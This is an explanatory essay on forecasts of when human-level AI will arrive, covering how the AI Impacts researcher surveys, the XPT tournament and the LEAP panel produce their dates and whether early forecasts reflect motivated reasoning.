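# Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, and the charge that short timelines are motivated reasoning

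## What is a forecast of human-level AI, and what does it mean to call one motivated?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and amateurs on prediction websites have published dates for its arrival, ranging from 2027 to the next century. Some critics say that people who give early dates are driven by a desire for money or status, or by hope or fear, and that evidence comes second. Others make the same complaint about people who give late dates.

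People care about the dates because their plans depend on them. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner describes the debate before ChatGPT. People with "short timelines" thought very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and wanted to start on safety research and international agreements immediately. People with "long timelines" didn't expect it in the next 30 years or so, and wanted to work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions instead. Short timelines were a bold view then. Toner points to a 2016 essay that takes 8,500 words to justify a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Having a short timeline now means putting much of the probability on arrival within about ten years.

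### One forecast, several dates

A "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date when a specified kind of AI will arrive. The forecaster gives a 50% chance that it arrives by the median date and a 10% chance that it arrives by the 10% date. The most likely year (the mode) is the single year with the highest probability. A headline such as "AGI by 2030" could refer to any of these. They usually differ because the distribution is lopsided. Human-level AI cannot arrive before today, but it could take a century or never come, so the distribution has a long tail of late dates and the median is usually later than the most likely year.

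Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, has given since 2018. His group also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress in that year. The year 2027 appears in both the survey and the list, and it has three different meanings across the two.

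| Forecast | What "2027" is | Median of the same forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | 10% date | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | Most likely year | 2028 | AI Futures Project |
| Kokotajlo, January 2025 | Median date | 2027 | AI Futures Project |

Newspapers have made this mistake. Around the start of 2026, the Guardian, the Independent and others reported that Kokotajlo's group had pushed back its forecast. The AI Futures Project complained that the papers had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the output of a new model run at its median settings, which were those of a colleague of Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, but his median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller delay than one counted from 2027.

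People also tend to leave out a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. The researchers in the 2023 survey answered assuming that science continues "without major negative disruption". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the newest forecast from Kokotajlo's group, assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. If governments imposed a pause next year and human-level AI did not arrive when predicted, that forecast would not have failed.

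### Forecasts of what?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common target of these forecasts and the most loosely defined. Toner avoids the term because experts use it so differently. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he proposes testing whether a system that has learned only what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity by itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition used by Metaculus,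 a forecasting website, requires some robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls this definition both too strict and too lax, because a system could lack the robotics and still do remote office work, or meet every condition and be unable to do most remote jobs.

The survey by Grace and colleagues uses two other terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions require only that this be feasible, not that anyone adopt it. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI for something less demanding, machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

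Transformative AI is any AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, regardless of how it works internally. The automated coder is a narrower milestone. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, consider it reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

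Some of these bars are higher than others, so a company could have an automated coder years before it has a machine that outdoes every kind of professional. Forecasts also target different stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major effect on jobs until 2045" may both be right. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across the sector, although software spreads faster than wiring.

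Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labour (FAOL), though a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. Clearer definitions would not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

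In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted AGI in 2050 and gave a 25% chance that it would arrive after 2065, even assuming that it arrives before 2100.

### Five explanations for an early date

Suppose someone's date is much earlier than most people's. At least five things could explain it, and only two of them need a motive.

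The bluntest kind of motivated forecast is a strategic one, in which the speaker publicly gives a date he knows to be different from the one he privately believes. A founder might tell investors three years and plan for ten. If a short forecast is strategic, the speaker's budgets, private messages, anonymous answers and personal savings should all point to a later date than his speeches do, and the date should shift with the audience. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Hassabis acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. That is an admission about tone, and it does not show that he privately doubts the date he gives, 2028 or 2029. There is a small piece of evidence that Kokotajlo's public and private dates match. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need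 some money within three years, because that was when he reached a 50% chance of AGI. People do not usually arrange their finances around a date they have made up, though he did say this in public.

A forecaster engaged in motivated reasoning sincerely believes the date he gives, but what he wants to be true, or would gain from believing, influences his conclusion without his noticing. He would give the same early date in an anonymous survey. One sign of motivated reasoning is that he readily accepts benchmark results that show fast progress but scrutinizes those that show slow progress. Another is that his date changes when his own stake changes but the evidence hasn't.

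Anyone who calls a short timeline motivated reasoning has to say what the motive is, since hope and fear can bias a forecast in different directions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's reaction to his group's latest forecast: "I am scared, sad, and angry." That reaction doesn't fit well with wishful thinking, though he could still gain attention or standing from an early date. His dates have also moved in both directions. His median for AGI went from 2027 in January 2025 to the end of 2030 a year later, before his forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. If motive alone explained his forecasts, it is hard to see why he would have delayed his median by more than three years.

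A selection effect can skew forecasts even when nobody reasons badly. Suppose a thousand people have honest median dates spread evenly from 2030 to 2080, so that their average is 2055. If only those with dates before 2040 find the subject urgent enough to work on, the average among those who take it up as a job is 2035. If selection explains the skew, people should have held early dates before they joined the field, and the skew should shrink in a wider sample.

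Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, used to apply a discount for this. In 2021, when his own median was about 2060, he assumed that people in AI and AI safety were "biased toward / selected for" short timelines. Bias and selection are quite different explanations, and selection alone doesn't easily explain why his own date changed after he joined. In mid-2024 it moved from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks part of the reason was spending time around people with shorter timelines. He may have been conforming, or he may have learned something from them.

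The planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take, even when similar projects have overrun before. Students do this with essays that nobody pays them to write, so the fallacy does not depend on any gain. It predicts that a laboratory head will be too early about his own system but realistic about a rival's. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found company leaders slightly too optimistic. He reckons a reader would have done well to interpret their "six months" as six to 18 months. That looks like the planning fallacy, though deliberate hype would produce the same overrun.

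Finally, people who forecast an early arrival may know more. In that case, outsiders' forecasts should move towards insiders' as the facts come out, and the early group's forecasts should prove more accurate over time. Todd's tally gives some support to this explanation, since superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range political questions) and AI experts outside the companies' leadership had expected slower progress than occurred. But these were short-range questions, and nobody can yet score forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

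A more direct test came in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, put four researchers inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that AI development there was running, very roughly, at twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up development 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance, and they moved their forecast dates earlier. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, asks why anyone was surprised, when people inside the companies had already been saying as much. On the other hand, Mother Jones points out that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small community. Agreement among people who already share most of their premises is weaker evidence than doubters changing their minds, and so far only some doubters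 have partly changed theirs.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same person. 80,000 Hours says that company leaders are bound to be bullish and have an interest in hyping their work and raising funds, but that they also have the best view of the next generation of systems. Each explanation applies equally well to late forecasts, except the planning fallacy, which has no obvious counterpart. One reader of Toner's essay recalls someone asking a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their job. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". They may know too little about AI or know how hard their physics is, and they may also dislike the idea of AI doing their job.

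### Incentive, bias and error

An incentive is a fact about a person's situation that means they would benefit from favouring one conclusion. Examples are owning shares that rise when investors expect AI soon and having a reputation that rests on scepticism. A bias is a steady departure from what the evidence supports. An incentive is a reason to check for bias, but it doesn't prove that bias exists. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation may still operate only on patients who need it.

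A forecast's error is the distance between the forecast and what happens, and it is separate from any bias in the reasoning behind it. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence in 2026 gives a median of 2045, a hopeful engineer says 2032, and human-level AI arrives in 2034. The engineer was two years too early and the fair-minded forecaster 11 years too late, even though the engineer reasoned worse. So proof that people who forecast an early arrival are biased would not show that human-level AI will come late, and an early arrival would not show that they had reasoned well.

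### When a motive is relevant

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy. Much of the case for early dates consists of arguments that anyone can inspect. For example, METR publishes time horizons for AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their automated-coder date earlier in April 2026, partly because they now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo's fears and finances don't affect whether the data support that estimate.

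Good criticism of a forecast need not question the forecasters' motives. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calls the forecasters competent and honest but argues that they are mistaken. He says internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trend implies.

Forecasts that rest on a person's word are different. Hassabis says of AGI, "It's soon", and the public cannot see what he sees. How much his statement should count depends on how much more likely he would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a listener starts with a 30% belief that AGI is close. If a company head would say so nine times in ten when it is close and three times in ten when it is not, hearing him say it should raise the listener's belief to about 56%. If the need for funding would lead him to say it eight times in ten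 even when AGI is not close, the listener's belief should rise only to about 33%. The motive removes nearly all of the statement's weight as evidence, but the statement still slightly favors a close date, so a listener who drops below 30% on hearing it has overcorrected.

Most published forecasts mix argument and testimony. The April 2026 update rested partly on Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6, then a new Anthropic model, which led him to cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. Readers can rerun the forecasting model with either number, but they can't check the impression that led him to change it. METR's report on Anthropic has the same problem on a larger scale, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Readers can check the published reasoning but have only METR's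 word for the redacted parts. METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, so for those parts it is fair to ask what METR would lose by displeasing the company.

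## How do surveys of AI researchers arrive at a date?

In a survey of AI researchers, thousands of people each give a few numbers, usually without reasons, and the organisers combine them into a single date that may not match any respondent's answer. Grace and colleagues, for example, fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves to get a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. A different wording of the question would have moved that date by decades, so it is hard to judge whether the researchers' motives shifted it without first knowing how much the method can.

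In 1973 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie published a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Most answers were split fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Survey organisers now ask for probabilities instead, so a respondent can call human-level AI unlikely within ten years without ruling it out.

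### Who answers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It defines an AI researcher as someone who published at a leading venue in the previous year. The first two surveys went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 the organisers added three more conferences and a journal.

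The researchers who ran the 2023 survey collected about 21,800 names and emailed the 20,066 people whose addresses they found. About 1,600 messages bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) took part, compared with 17% in 2022.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says the organisers tried to keep people's opinions from deciding who took part. They wrote to each researcher individually, didn't let the survey spread by word of mouth, and described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". They also first offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone.

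The respondents know AI, but they aren't trained forecasters, and the median respondent had spent only five years in their area. Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. The survey took about 16 minutes, so many respondents probably worked out their dates on the spot.

### Turning three answers into a curve

The software assigns questions to respondents at random. The 2023 survey produced 1,714 usable sets of answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), where machines can do every task, and 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL), where machines can do every occupation.

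The survey also randomly assigns each respondent one of two question forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents give the number of years until the chance of arrival reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they give the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The HLMI question uses 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which the organisers kept so that the results would stay comparable.) Each respondent therefore gives three pairs of a year and a probability.

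Three points don't make a full timeline, so Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to them. This is a standard family of lopsided curves for waiting times. The probability density at time *t* is

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. The number θ stretches the curve along the time axis and *k* sets its shape. If *k* is 1, the chance of arrival in any given year, assuming it hasn't happened yet, never changes. If *k* is above 1, that chance starts low and grows.

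Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance of human-level AI within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 reaches those probabilities at about 4.9, 20 and 53 years. The fit is close but not exact because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three arbitrary points.

The fitted curve also produces estimates that respondents never gave. Someone who gives a 30% chance within 40 years hasn't named a date for 50%, so that date comes from the formula. This matters more for FAOL, where the averaged curve reached 50% only after 93 years. Respondents with the fixed-years form answered no questions about dates beyond 50 years, so if they gave less than 50% by then, the shape of the gamma curve determines their median date.

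A gamma curve also always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that human-level AI is impossible. In 2023 Grace and colleagues entered answers of "never" as 100 million years, and they report that the exact number made no difference. They also excluded 555 answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell over time, since the chance that something has happened by 2050 can't be lower than the chance that it has happened by 2040.

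### Averaging the curves

For each future year, Grace and colleagues average the respondents' probabilities that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will have arrived by then. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which can be far from the average of the respondents' individual median dates.

Take two respondents with exponential curves (gamma curves with *k* = 1). One has a median of 10 years and the other a median of 100. Their probabilities of arrival by year *t* are 1 − 2^(−t/10) and 1 − 2^(−t/100). The mean of the two is 50% when

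2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100) = 1

which gives *t* ≈ 26 years. At that point the first respondent is 83.5% sure that HLMI has arrived and the second is 16.5% sure. The mean of the two medians is 55 years, more than twice as long, and by year 55 the averaged curve has already reached 65%.

Early answers affect the averaged date more than late ones in this example. Halving the first respondent's median from 10 years to 5 lowers the averaged date from 26 years to about 16, while doubling the second's from 100 years to 200 raises it only to about 32. So averaging curves protects the result from a few people who name the year 3000 better than from a few who name next year. Critics who worry about overexcited respondents have a reasonable point, though in a survey of thousands it takes many such people to change the result much.

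Early answers have the most influence on the 10% date. Grace and colleagues' 2023 curve for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027. It would do so even if one researcher in five gave HLMI a 50% chance by then and the other four gave it none, so a typical researcher may not have given a 10% chance by 2027.

The 2016 survey shows how much the method of summarizing answers can change the dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on that survey, reports median answers for FAOL of 50 years for a 10% chance and 100 years for a 50% chance, or 2066 and 2116. The averaged curve for the same survey reaches 10% in 2036, 30 years earlier than the median answer, and 50% in 2138, 22 years later. Some of the difference may come from the form of the question, because people given the fixed-years form didn't name dates and so couldn't have contributed to those medians.

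### The dates since 2016

The fourth survey went out in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, the organisers invited 19,874 people who had published at the six venues in 2023. Of these, 2,052 (10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people who had received the invitation by mistake.

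| Survey | Respondents | Median date for HLMI | Median date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The medians in the table are the years in which the averaged curves reach 50%. Each respondent sees only some of the questions, so each median is based on fewer people than the survey's total. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so the rise in its median from 2138 to 2164 may not reflect a real change in opinion.

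The HLMI date hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then came forward by 13 years in about 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Sampling doesn't seem to explain the jump. Grace and colleagues found a difference too large to attribute to chance among people given the fixed-probabilities form. The 2023 survey added four venues, but people who had published at the two original conferences gave almost the same HLMI date as everyone else.

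The survey can't show why researchers changed their minds. They had just seen a large advance in AI, but they had also seen money and public attention pour into their field, which is when a critic would expect motivated reasoning to get worse. Dates for nearer and more concrete goals moved much less. Across 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the expected date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Excitement could explain why the date for the distant goal moved so much more, but so could a sound inference that one general method might soon handle many tasks at once.

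The 2042 date also doesn't reflect AI progress in 2025 or 2026, because the respondents answered 21 months before publication. Portfolio reports that, according to the organisers, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey gets its names.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in late 2019 and published the results in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. They invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 took part. The 50% date was 2060, in line with the AI Impacts surveys before and after it, but the target was easier. Machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. If respondents had read the definitions carefully, the easier target should have produced an earlier date.

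Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. The group's combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, so it did not get earlier as the field boomed. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, but this is one of the few cases in which anyone has asked the same researchers twice.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In 2023 the researchers put full automation of labour (FAOL) 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict himself. But the software assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. Neither selection nor motive can explain the gap, because company employees, people worried about AI and sceptics were as likely to get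 one question as the other.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the gap without settling on any. If respondents understood HLMI and FAOL as the same event, the whole gap is a framing effect, caused by the wording alone. Respondents may also see the two as less closely connected than the definitions imply. For example, someone might believe that a machine could do every task on a nurse's list of duties but doubt that it could do the nurse's job.

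The instructions also differed, since only respondents given the HLMI question had to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Those given the FAOL question could allow for wars and bans. That should push FAOL dates later, but it would explain most of the 69-year gap only if respondents thought such disruption very likely or very long-lasting.

The lead-in seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They had therefore just been thinking about a job they considered especially hard to automate. HLMI respondents were not asked these questions first. The organisers could test this explanation by putting the FAOL question first for half of the respondents.

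The largest category of jobs that respondents named, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work, which is their own field. This may be because they know better than anyone how hard that work is, or because they don't want to be replaced.

The curve-fitting may also widen the gap, because much of the FAOL curve near its median lies beyond the latest year that fixed-years respondents were asked about.

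Another question gives some idea of which date is closer to what researchers see in their work. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance that area had covered in that time. They then projected each person's reported progress forward at a constant rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Most respondents had also seen progress speed up during their careers, so a constant rate is, if anything, too slow. But human-level performance in one area, such as speech recognition, is much easier to reach than human-level performance at everything.

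### Did the wrong people answer?

The response rate was 15%, so there could be a selection effect, meaning that the people who took part differ from those who didn't. A survey about the future of AI may appeal more to researchers who expect human-level AI soon than to those who think the subject is silly.

Grace and colleagues checked for non-response bias by comparing random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. They used public information on gender, region, the year each person started a PhD, citations, and work in industry or academia. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

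The paper's abstract sums this up as most groups responding "at similar rates", which is a generous description of the figure for industry. Uneven response rates affect the date only if the groups that were less likely to respond also give different dates. For most characteristics, Grace and colleagues found no statistically significant link with the dates people gave. Some of those comparisons had only 36 to 65 people in each group, so they could have missed a difference of several years.

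Forecasts did differ by region, with people who took their first degree in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They responded at 84% of the average rate and made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question. In a balanced survey, their share would have been about 46%. Adding those seven percentage points would make the overall date less than a year earlier.

The shortage of people from industry is awkward for anyone who thinks that company employees are dragging the date forward, because the survey has too few of them. (Whether people with more at stake give earlier dates is a separate matter.)

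But public records can't show what people believe. Two researchers of the same age, region and citation count may feel quite differently about AI. So Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much they had thought about the subject. They found that 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would come, and 10.3% had thought that much about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If AI enthusiasts and worriers had been heavily overrepresented in the survey, these shares should have been larger.

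Suppose a group of that size, a tenth of the respondents, were certain that HLMI would arrive tomorrow. The averaged curve reached 50% after 24 years, so the other nine-tenths must have averaged about 44% by then. If their curve were exponential, it would reach 50% after about 28 years, so removing the group would move the date from 2047 to about 2051. The real curve has a longer tail than an exponential one, so the change might be somewhat larger, but the assumption about the group is also far too extreme, which exaggerates the change.

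This limits how much a committed minority in the sample could distort the result. It doesn't help if respondents as a whole expect slightly earlier dates than the people who deleted the email. AI Impacts has some indirect evidence on this. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, and respondents answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. If the subject put sceptics off, more of them should have quit once they found out what the survey was about. But about 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything.

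Grace's strongest test leaves out everyone who had thought more than "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The test concerned only the risk of human extinction, for which the median answer is 5% with or without those people. The same check would be useful for the dates.

Grace acknowledges that the results could still be biased by who chooses to take part. AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, and a handful have written to make sure their colleagues received the invitation. Some people decline on principle. Of the 12 people who explained why they were declining in 2024, two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Grace suggests that the organisers could offer some people much more than $50 and see whether the answers change. If a well-paid group with a high response rate gave the same dates as everyone else,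 the worry about participation would mostly disappear.

The organisers could have motives of their own. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and both fund work on the dangers of advanced AI. Grace replies that money for this kind of research has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to reintroduce it for the funders. Readers have only her word for her motives, but they can check the results because the team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised data. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also announces open-source code by Tom Adamczewski that anyone can use to rerun the analysis.

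### A poll of 103

Most polls of researchers are less careful. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including papers that were not peer-reviewed. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer was therefore between about 2029 and 2031, more than ten years earlier than the 2042 date from the latest AI Impacts survey.

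Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. HLMI is a much more demanding standard because it covers every task, including physical ones. The Cybernews result is therefore not evidence that researchers' timelines have shortened sharply since 2024.

The Cybernews survey also differs in format from the AI Impacts surveys. Each Cybernews respondent picked one time band, so the results show how many people chose each one. A researcher who gives AGI a 40% chance within two years and a 60% chance within eight would presumably pick a later band, and the results would leave out the 40% chance, which an AI Impacts survey would include.

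The sample is also small. Even if the 103 people were selected at random, the true share who think AGI exists could easily be anywhere from 14% to 30%. A larger poll would narrow that range but would not by itself make the sample representative. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents than AI Impacts had in 2023, but AI Impacts puts the 2025 survey's response rate at only 4%.

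### Wording and motive compared

Wording has large effects even within the HLMI question. In 2023, respondents given the fixed-probabilities form gave a combined median of 17 years, or 2040, while those given the fixed-years form gave 34 years, or 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The fixed-years form also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

Critics of short timelines seldom say by how many years they think motives shorten a forecast. It would be a strong accusation to say that enthusiasm leads researchers in a survey like this one to halve the time to human-level AI. Yet asking the same question in two different forms changes the answer by about that much, and nobody gains from the difference. Benjamin Todd's rule that "six months" from a company leader may mean up to 18 allows for a threefold difference, but it concerns short-range promises by people with products to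 sell. The difference between the survey's dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is larger still. In 2023, the FAOL date was almost four times as far away as the HLMI date.

These effects suggest that most researchers hold their dates loosely, so hope or fashion may sway them as easily as a question's wording does. The effects don't show that researchers are free of bias. Averaging cancels errors that go in different directions, so a thousand careless but independent guesses can produce a decent estimate. But it doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, and a larger sample only measures that bias more precisely.

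Because of these framing effects, critics can't infer from an early date alone that researchers' motives have biased their forecasts. The same researchers who gave 2047 would have given 2057 or 2116 in reply to another question. Comparisons are safer than single dates. The organisers have kept the wording almost identical since 2016, so a change between surveys probably reflects a real change of opinion. Two groups of respondents who received the same mix of forms can also be compared, because any effect of the wording should be about the same in both.

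Motives can also affect how writers quote a survey. Using only accurate figures from the 2023 survey, a writer who wants human-level AI to sound close can cite a 10% chance by 2027 or a 50% chance by 2040, and one who wants it to sound remote can cite 2116.

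## How do forecasting panels, prediction platforms and models arrive at a date?

A typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey spent about a quarter of an hour on the whole questionnaire. Other forecasters spend much longer on the date alone. Some join panels where they argue with one another, some compete for points on public websites, and some build models that calculate a date from trends in computing power or in what AI systems can do. In all these methods, hope, fear or money can change the date only where a person has to make a judgement, for example in wording the question, guessing an input or adjusting the result.

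### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

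The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, their best strategy is to do the same. But nobody checks the group's answer against what happens, so forecasters who all make the same mistake can score as well as if they were all correct.

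During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. These figures don't show whether the superforecasters persuaded each other with good arguments or settled on a date that sounded respectable.

Participants forecast the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by a given year that AGI exists. They also forecast the date of "advanced AI", defined as a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

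| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

The last row comes from only five people for the Bostrom question and nine for the date. All of them stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

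After the tournament, the Institute sent participants an unrewarded survey, in which the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. This stricter definition explains some of the drop. The change in respondents may also have contributed, since 78 superforecasters answered the survey and only about 30 had answered the Bostrom question.

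Neither of these explains why, in the same survey, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. Anything that happens before 2070 also happens before 2100, so some of these forecasters must have contradicted themselves. Evidently, people who are excellent at forecasting events a year away can still be careless when forecasting events decades away.

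Forecasters chosen for their skill also disagree about the date. Hadshar also reports that in January 2023 Samotsvety, a team of accomplished forecasters, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. Samotsvety used a different definition and had seen ChatGPT, but the gap between 31% and the tournament's 1% is still very large.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters every month. It also surveys the public for comparison. Because the panel returns to the same people, researchers can tell whether a shift in the forecasts came from people changing their minds or from different people answering. 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first wave in summer 2025 and the eighth in spring 2026.

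The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a two-part question about AGI. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this, assuming it happens. The median expert said 80% for the first part and 2050 for the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 80% and 2047.

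The year 2050 is therefore later than it looks, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. To find the date by which AGI has a 50% chance overall, one needs the year when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, or about 2057. In the same way, the chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20%. (These are approximations, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

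The Institute chose the panel itself to judge whether AGI exists. This avoids a brittle checklist, but panelists have to forecast each other's opinions as well as the technology. If economists on the panel are reluctant to call any machine generally intelligent, that will push the date back, even if such a machine arrives early. People who stand to lose status to the machine might be especially reluctant.

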